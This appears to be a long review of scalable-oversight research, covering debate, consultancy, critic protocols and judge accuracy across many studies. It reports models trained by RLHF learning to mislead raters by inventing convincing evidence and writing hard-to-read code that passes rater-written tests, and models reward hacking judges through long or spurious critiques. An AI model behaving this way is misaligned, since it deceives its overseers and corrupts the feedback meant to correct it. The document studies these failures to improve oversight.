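*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training can affect human raters. The experiment restricted only the raters' time, and they weren't laypeople facing an unfamiliar field. For QuALITY, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. These raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the right one of two answers. For programming problems, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

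The same people rated outputs from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. For QuALITY, one model was trained on a reward modeled on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate study, and another on a reward modeled on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot mostly wrote a few simple tests.

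| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. When the reward was based on verdicts, raters were wrong more than half of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes before and after training, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

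The models had learned to make mistakes that the raters were bad at catching. On QuALITY, they invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. One program passed every test a rater had written but only 27% of the official tests. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled raters far less often.

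These models were small, at about seven billion parameters each, and Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' ability or give them more time. The result still affects how to read the experiments with exam questions, because Bowman's and Recchia's participants faced models that hadn't trained on how those participants judged answers. Deferring to such a model gives a score equal to its accuracy. If developers use the raters' verdicts as a reward, the model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and careful raters lose some of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

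### A simulated non-expert who knows what the expert wants

Researchers have since applied the sandwich design to tasks without multiple-choice answers, such as the website specifications that Zhou and colleagues studied. They mostly used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, as the non-expert. Their method breaks the specification into a tree of small decisions. At each step, the non-expert picks or ranks a few options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know", and the system uses the replies to choose its next questions. Another language model then counts how many requirements from a detailed target document appear in the finished specification.

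Over 37 test cases, the method satisfied 67% of the requirements when GPT-5 wrote the specification, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 36% to 55%, which the paper reports as its headline relative improvement of 54%. The gain is smaller when measured against the 46% that Gemini scored when it wrote the specification with no conversation.

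The simulated user is a non-expert only in a limited sense. The researchers told it to answer like someone without expertise, but they also gave it the target document, which contained the information the grader would use to score the result. The model it was supervising didn't have that information. In the exam experiments, the model knows things that the person doesn't, and the person has to decide whether to believe it. Here the user knows what the website should do, and the system has to draw out that knowledge by asking easy questions. People who commission software do face this problem, but solving it doesn't show that the user could spot a technical mistake.

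Zhou and colleagues also hired one human non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5 from a given set of requirements. The specifications improved as the person answered more questions, much as they had with the simulated user.

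## The same protocols when nothing is hidden from the judge

The experiments with hidden stories and those with exam questions used different judges, questions and protocols, so comparing their scores can't show whether a protocol that closes an information gap also closes a skill gap. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested this more directly by running the same protocols with the same models on both kinds of task. On some tasks, they hid an article from the judge. On the others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only possible advantage was greater ability.

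### Nine tasks and four judges

The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced every question to two possible answers.

| Task | Questions | What the judge can't see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the right answer |
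| GPQA | The same | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and university exams | Nothing |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems, answered with short programs | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logical deductions from artificial premises | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | Nothing |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | Nothing |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the only judge that could process images. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. At each turn, a debater wrote four drafts and used the one that Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive. When an article was hidden from the judge, debaters could quote it, and software checked the quotes.

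Each judge also answered the questions alone and, on the first three tasks in the table, with the hidden text.

### What each judge gained from debate

The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone. The last column covers the five text tasks with nothing hidden.

| Judge | Text hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
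| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better with debate | Worse with debate |

On the image questions, debate made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate has little or no benefit when nothing is hidden. Even GPT-3.5's gain (p = 0.037) is weak evidence of a benefit, because the p-value is only just below the usual threshold and the researchers made the same comparison for four judges.

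The results with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge are less informative about supervising a stronger model, because the debaters were the same model, but they are very informative about the effect of hiding a text. Debate helped this judge when only the debaters had the text, and hurt it when nothing was hidden. An information gap is therefore enough to make debate look useful, even if the judge is as capable as the debaters. When the judge has all the information, it can probably think of the debaters' arguments for itself, and a persuasive case for the wrong answer may lead it to abandon the right one.

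Khan and colleagues had also reported a few results on other datasets without hidden information, where debate did no better than letting the judge answer directly. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the judge in those experiments was the same model as the debaters, so the results don't show whether debate would help a weaker judge. Chatbots' reluctance to defend wrong answers probably doesn't explain why debate didn't help, because a debater who argues half-heartedly for a wrong answer should make the judge's task easier.

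A high baseline may explain part of this result. A judge who can see a maths problem can often solve it, which leaves less room for improvement than when the judge hasn't read the story in question. But this can't explain why debate made two of the judges worse.

All four judges did best on the hidden-text tasks when they read the text themselves. This held even for Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debates about the text. The judges could evidently make good use of the text, which suggests that much of what they had lacked was information. An overseer who had such a text would do better to give it to the judge than to arrange a debate about it.

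### Why debate still beat consultancy

On the text tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not the researchers had hidden anything from them. This result is compatible with debate being useless, so it doesn't show that debate also works across a skill gap.

Suppose a judge would get 80% of questions right alone and still gets 80% right after a debate. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time might bring the judge down to 70%. Debate would then beat consultancy by ten points without making the judge more accurate than they were alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that strong evidence for debate would be a significant improvement over the unaided judge, which they didn't find in general.

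The strength of the debaters also mattered less when nothing was hidden. The researchers rated five debaters by how often they persuaded a judge, as Khan and colleagues had done. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information they can't get themselves. If so, the promising link between persuasiveness and accuracy in hidden-story experiments may partly reflect the debaters' skill at finding evidence.

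### The same science questions with and without an explanation

GPQA allows the closest comparison because it appears in both groups of tasks. In the version with a hidden text, the debaters read an expert's detailed explanation of the right answer and can quote it to the judge. In the other version, nobody has an explanation.

This pair keeps the subject, difficulty and models the same, so it removes many of the differences between, say, science-fiction stories and maths problems. But it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding something from the judge, because the judge knows the same amount before the debate in both versions and only the debaters' knowledge differs.

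Without the explanation, the debaters may not know the answer to a hard physics question, and the one defending the right answer may give bad reasons for it. With the explanation, both can see which answer is right, and the honest one can quote a correct argument. Better results with the explanation could therefore come from the debaters knowing more or from access to verifiable evidence. To find out how hiding the explanation from the judge affects the result, researchers would also need a debate in which the judge reads it.

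In a debate about a story, a verified quote proves that the text describes an event, and any literate judge can understand it. When the quote comes from a GPQA explanation, verification proves that an expert wrote it. The judge can then believe it without understanding the chemistry, because the expert was trying to explain the right answer. Using such quotes breaks the sandwiching rule that non-experts may not use anything experts wrote earlier. It also makes lying harder than it would be with a neutral source, because the dishonest debater has to find support in a text written to justify the correct answer.

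The pair is too small to support a firm conclusion. With 128 questions and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about eight points in either direction, and Kenton and colleagues tested for significance across each group of tasks, not on GPQA alone. The forum post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports that debate also failed on GPQA when the judge and debaters differed only in ability and the judge had no extra training.

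### Judges who heard the right argument and rejected it

In the hidden-story experiments, the honest debater often lost by overlooking the passage that settled the question. To see what goes wrong when the judge has all the facts, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly.

Twelve of the judge's mistakes came from PrOntoQA, which gives premises about an imaginary world and asks for a conclusion, such as whether a cat called Fae is herbivorous. The wrong answer is a chain of reasoning in which "is" has been changed to "is not" or the reverse. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge didn't make use of the criticism.

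The 12 mistakes on TruthfulQA were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in another two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. One was a logical error, and one could not be resolved without checking an outside source.

There were only 24 debates, and the judge was as capable as the debaters. Still, the PrOntoQA mistakes illustrate a problem that rarely arises when a story is hidden from the judge. A debater can make the decisive argument without the judge recognizing that it is decisive. Finding the flaw is therefore not enough, though stronger debaters might explain it more clearly.

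Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding didn't reliably help either, and sometimes lowered their accuracy. The researchers suspect that weaker judges then followed their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Going from one round to three made no significant difference.

### When the stronger model chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy and its counterpart, open debate. In open debate, one debater (the protagonist) defends the answer it prefers, and an opponent has to defend the other.

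The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept only the existing consultancies and debates in which the model had been assigned the answer it preferred. It preferred the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. These figures are also the deference baselines.

In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so they were accurate only when it was right. Open debate made judges somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right but much more accurate when it was wrong.

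Overall accuracy can conceal this difference. It depends on how often the stronger model is right (c), how often the judge is right in those cases (a), and how often the judge is right in the remaining cases (b):

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Take a model that is right 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees scores 84% and catches none of its mistakes. A judge who accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones scores 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 83.6%. The second judge has a slightly lower score but catches half of the mistakes. (These judges are invented to show the arithmetic.)

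In the experiment, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge scored about the same with both, and weaker judges scored lower with open debate. But if developers used the verdicts as a reward, open consultancy would reward the model's mistakes about as much as its right answers. Open debate would be less likely to reinforce those mistakes.

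The open conversations also show a weakness in assigning wrong answers at random. Judges were less accurate when a consultant defended a wrong answer it had chosen than when it defended one it had been assigned. For right answers, their accuracy was about the same either way. The researchers think this is because a model makes more mistakes on difficult questions, whereas random assignment makes it defend wrong answers on easy questions too. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore make a strong model's mistakes look easier to catch than they are.

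### Whether judges need practice

Kenton and colleagues remained fairly optimistic about debate, partly because their judges were chatbots with no particular training in judging debates. Developers mostly train and test chatbots on answering questions directly. Judging an argument between two other models is less familiar to them, so even a little practice might help.

The forum post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* gives this idea some support. With an ordinary GPT-3.5 judge, none of the debaters raised the judge's accuracy above its score without a debate. The experimenters then trained GPT-3.5 on debates between copies of GPT-4o, a stronger model. They present this training as necessary for their positive result, but couldn't try it on GPQA, which has too few questions to train on.

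The training was also fragile, as the results were negative again when the experimenters trained judges on debates by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Training a judge also requires the right answers, so developers would have to use easier questions and hope that the judge's skill carries over to questions no human can answer.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a format closer to ordinary use, on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it disagrees with. The paper compares this format with open consultancy using the same proposer.

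The researchers used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and a puzzle solution must match the correct grid exactly.

They measured judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's verdicts of one kind that are right, with recall, the share of such cases that the judge finds:

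F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, accuracy is 74%. The F1 score is 85% for "correct" verdicts and zero for "incorrect" ones, so macro-F1 is about 43%.

The table gives the share of problems that each model solved alone and the change in the judge's macro-F1 when a critic took part.

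| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

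The three large gains were statistically significant and the other two changes were not. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but remained significant.

These results are much better for debate than those from 2024. They also show that the gap in problem-solving ability between a model and its judge doesn't predict the benefit. On code, critiques from Qwen3.5-35B didn't help even though it had a 13-point lead over its judge, while critiques from Qwen3.5-122B helped with a lead of less than nine points.

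The researchers found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic had to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when given only the problem and the solution. A model can be good at writing programs without being good at finding mistakes in them. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as something to summarise rather than verify.

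When the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. The critic could, for example, give an input on which a program would fail, or point to a grid that contradicted the proposed rule in a logic puzzle.

Like verified quotes, these critiques reduce a hard problem to a small check that the judge can carry out. A judge who can't write a correct program may still be able to trace what a faulty one does with a particular input. Many medical or legal disputes may not contain such a check, and the researchers treat the extension to less verifiable fields as a hypothesis.

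The two conditions are also less certain than the gains. There were only five pairs, and the same two failed both conditions, so the data can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so some other ability that improves with capability might explain the difference.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. This agrees with the small effect of extra rounds in the 2024 experiments and with Arnesen and colleagues' finding that most of debate's advantage came from hearing a case for each answer. For a model that has not trained on debate, asking for one independent critique may work as well as a full debate and take less computation.

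### Letting the stronger models settle the dispute

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* argues that an information gap is a poor stand-in for a gap in ability, and proposes a protocol that leaves less for a weaker judge to decide. Two consultants start with different answers and look for the crux, the particular premise or step on which they disagree. They may change their minds after each exchange. The judge usually accepts their answer if they agree, and chooses between them if they don't.

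The researchers tested this on expert-level questions where the two consultants disagreed and at least one was right. The questions came from three collections, including GPQA. Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this protocol and 49.2% with debate, which is no better than choosing between the two answers at random.

A simplified version of the paper's formula shows where the improvement can come from:

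accuracy ≈ P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

Here q is the chance that the judge picks the right side when the consultants disagree. Suppose both consultants are right in 40% of cases, both are wrong in 20%, and they disagree in the other 40%. A judge who can only guess has a q of one half and scores 60%, which is the 40% where both consultants are right plus half of the 40% where they disagree. In a debate, the two debaters always disagree, so the same judge scores 50%.

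In this example, the judge hasn't become any better at detecting mistakes and has simply deferred to the consultants, who did the work. The paper acknowledges that both protocols are vulnerable if a consultant is dishonest. Its result is useful for combining the knowledge of honest models, but it provides little evidence about supervising a model that is trying to mislead the judge.

### Training the solver against a critic

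The experiments so far test already trained models, but debate is also meant to improve training itself. If the judge's verdict is the reward, a critic might stop a model from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking).

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human rater in RLHF with a model. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw the full problem but not the right answer, and was not trained during the experiment.

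1. The model writes a solution in the role of Alice.
2. In the debate condition, the same model writes a critique in the role of Bob.
3. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The researchers used the right answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model directly for matching them. The table gives the model's best accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on.

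| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, though the whole gap is less than five points. These scores measure how well the trained model solves problems, so the 45% isn't comparable with the shares in earlier sections, which are based on how well a judge chooses answers.

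Later in training, the reward of the model trained without a critic kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference is more important than the earlier one because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

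The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques above a limit of up to 150 words, but the limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. They think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debate.

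Wells and colleagues (2026) obtained a more worrying result in a similar experiment. According to Carro and colleagues, mathematical accuracy improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues say the critic did this by making spurious objections. They also note that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This limit also creates an artificial gap, but by weakening the model being supervised instead of withholding information from the judge.

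Kenton and colleagues avoided that limit by using harder problems, although their judge was also close to the model in ability. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems alone, and the model started training slightly below that level and then exceeded it. When they used a weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique compensated for this. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than they were in the code and logic experiment, where the debaters could not learn from the judge's verdicts.

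## Lay judges on real scientific claims

Most of the judges who could see everything the debaters saw were language models. People who judge claims about real science bring false beliefs about the subject, which neither those models nor the judges who were kept from reading a story were likely to have. Many people already have opinions about vaccines or nuclear fusion, some of them wrong, whereas someone who hasn't read a science-fiction story has no opinion about its plot.

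### How far outsiders fall short of specialists

GPQA, the set of science questions that outsiders tried to answer with web access, is a good measure of how much specialists know that educated outsiders don't. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports human scores on GPQA's 448 four-option questions. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in hindsight. Skilled outsiders spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and scored 34%.

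Guessing would give 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, the share of answers they know is:

share known = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

This gives 12% for the outsiders and 53% for the specialists. The outsiders therefore gained very little from half an hour of searching, whereas the unaided lay researchers whom Recchia and colleagues tested on law, surgery and Lojban found almost half of the answers.

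Many tests of language models use GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Choosing questions this way exaggerates the gap between specialists and outsiders, because a specialist who guessed correctly counts as someone who knew the answer, so new specialists would score below 100%.

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions, well below the specialists. The gap had closed by September 2026, when Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page of test results, put the best model at 95.45%. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated. Outsiders still can't answer the questions, but the deference baseline is now about 95%. The best model gets only nine of the 198 questions wrong, too few to test whether a judge can catch its mistakes.

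### Debates about ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues wanted easier questions, on which laypeople would have some belief, though often a false one. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, and a broader pair that the specific statements fall under.

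For supersonic aircraft, the broad question is whether anyone has built one that flies reliably. One specific question concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which restricted an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded such flights weren't viable. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the false statement more plausible.

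1. The participant chooses between the two broad statements.
2. The participant chooses between the two specific statements and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The participant reads a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. In the consultancy condition, the participant questions a single copy instead.
4. The participant chooses between the specific statements again and gives a new confidence.

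The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, told them not to look anything up, and kept 507 responses across five experiments. Each person judged one question. The debaters had no source text to quote.

The researchers required the dishonest debater to defend the broad falsehood as well as the specific one, to stop the two sides from drifting towards the same position in different words. In the supersonic debate, this rule also forces the dishonest debater into a bold claim. When one side describes Concorde's commercial service, the other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Anyone who remembers Concorde can reject this at once.

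| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, true broad belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Debate, false broad belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Consultancy, true broad belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
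| Consultancy, false broad belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 21.9% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not significantly change judges' accuracy, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in debate.

### What a start below 50% means

Judges started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, because some held beliefs that pointed to the wrong answer. Those with a false broad belief started at 20%. A debate has to undo such a belief before it can help these judges find the right answer, and a judge who dropped the belief and guessed would already score better. Nearly nine of the 16 points that judges gained overall only brought them back to chance.

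Judges with false beliefs improved the most, by about 24 percentage points, but their final accuracy was 44.4%, slightly below chance. Of the 36 who started with both a false broad belief and the wrong answer, 13 switched to the right answer. Neither group's gain was statistically significant on its own.

The debate group's low start was probably also partly bad luck. The consultancy group answered the same kind of questions and started at 51%. About one time in nine, a group of 92 people who were all guessing would land as far from 50% as the debate group did. An unlucky group tends to improve when its members guess again, whatever they have read in between.

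Guessing again can't easily explain the whole gain, though. Twenty-three judges changed their answer after the debate, and 19 of them changed it to the right one. If judges had switched at random, only about 13 or 14 of the 23 would have switched to the right answer, since 54 of the 92 judges started out wrong.

Two other groups read debates and answered alone before discussing the question with other people or with models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 judges and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105, but neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, the 324 judges' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about ten points is a better estimate of the effect than the first group's 16.

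Debate's lead over consultancy is also less certain than it appears in the table. After the exchange, the debate group was nine points ahead, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of 92 and 80. The difference in gains is larger mainly because the debate group started ten points lower.

Carro and colleagues tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval: 49% to 67%). The researchers see this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the interval includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the debates may not have helped judges answer the related questions.

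Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than letting judges talk to each other. The researchers formed artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote. The vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% after. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were also more accurate, at 74% compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis.

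### Model judges that already knew the answers

The same debates helped language model judges much less. The table shows some of the models that judged without being told what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
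| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues think these facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little for a debate to add. That doesn't explain why Gemma lost 25 points. They suggest that small models are poor at evaluating a strong debater's arguments. Kenton and colleagues thought much the same about their weakest judge.

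To make the models more like misinformed people, the researchers also told them what to believe about each topic. Half the time they supplied the false broad belief, and overall accuracy fell to about 50%. When given the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%.

These scores are hard to interpret because the model was playing a part, unlike a person who actually holds a false belief about fusion. It was instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. If the model stays wrong, it may be unpersuaded, or it may be following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

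Letting a model judge gather its own evidence may not protect it from bias either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) measured how often a biasing cue changed a model judge's verdict from right to wrong. This happened even when the judges could investigate for themselves, and more often when they took more steps. The extra steps may not have caused the errors, since judges may take more steps on harder cases.

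### Why the researchers hid nothing

Carro and colleagues didn't give the debaters a text hidden from the judge. They argue in an appendix that a future system is likely to exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge all at once, and that a single withheld document represents only a small part of that gap. They also repeat Kenton and colleagues' concern that verified quotes and privileged access to the answer make it hard to see the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

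They relied on three other signs that the judge was weaker than the debater: the participants weren't specialists, the debating model scored higher than the judging models on standard benchmarks, and the judges' accuracy before each debate showed how much they already knew. They didn't report how often the debater knew the right answer, reasoning that a debater defending a falsehood needs persuasiveness as well as knowledge.

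This is a reasonable case for using real ignorance, but ignorance isn't necessarily a lack of skill. Most people could find out in a minute whether anyone has photographed a black hole, but the researchers had asked the participants not to look it up. The researchers describe the questions as simple in structure and hard only in content. GPQA's outsiders failed even with access to the whole web, whereas these judges probably would have succeeded with it. The experiment mainly adds the false belief to the hidden-story design.

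The answer key is also less reliable than GPQA's, because no specialists checked the statements. For example, one of the broad statements marked "true" is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A specialist might object that printing tissue is a long way from printing a working kidney.

Assigning the sides may also have made the false statements easier to reject, as it seems to have done in Kenton and colleagues' consultancies. Carro and several of the same colleagues found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025).

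### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had stronger opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. They gave one verdict before and one after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as debaters or as a consultant. The judges could ask questions. The models could cite a pool of web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false version of a claim. The judges couldn't read any of the pages, so a genuine citation showed them only that somebody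 had published the statement.

| | Before | After debate | Before | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges' accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). Rahman and colleagues emphasise the 15-point gap among mainstream judges. The gap among sceptics was five points and wasn't significant (p = 0.2). But debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy misled the mainstream judges. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of the mainstream group still had it at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

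The researchers also scored the judges' confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right and 0 if not). A judge who is 80% sure scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, so lower scores are better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 the judges would have scored by saying 50% every time.

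Part of debate's lead may come from differences between the judges. The consultancies came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better at weighing arguments, although they started with almost the same accuracy. The seven-point gain within debates doesn't depend on comparing different sets of judges, but it was still measured in a selected group.

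The experiment also tests false beliefs less directly than its recruitment of sceptical judges suggests. Before receiving any help, these judges were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream ones. General distrust of vaccines evidently has little bearing on how people judge a claim about antibody levels in men. In the experiment on unfamiliar technologies, where each specific falsehood followed from a broad one, the corresponding difference among debate judges was 42 points.

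### Lower scores than with hidden stories

Debate improved human accuracy in both experiments, as it seems to have done with hidden stories, but the final scores here are much lower. The table compares them with those of Khan and colleagues' human judges. Nobody measured a ceiling for the scientific claims, so the last row assumes 100% for all three.

| | Khan and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
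|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Stories with a clear answer in the text | COVID-19 claims | Ten technologies |
| Beliefs beforehand | Almost none | Mainstream or sceptical | About half false |
| Debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Evidence | Quotes checked by software | Web pages, some unreliable | No sources supplied |
| Length | Three rounds of about 100 words per side | Three rounds, with questions from the judge | Three turns of up to 100 words per side |
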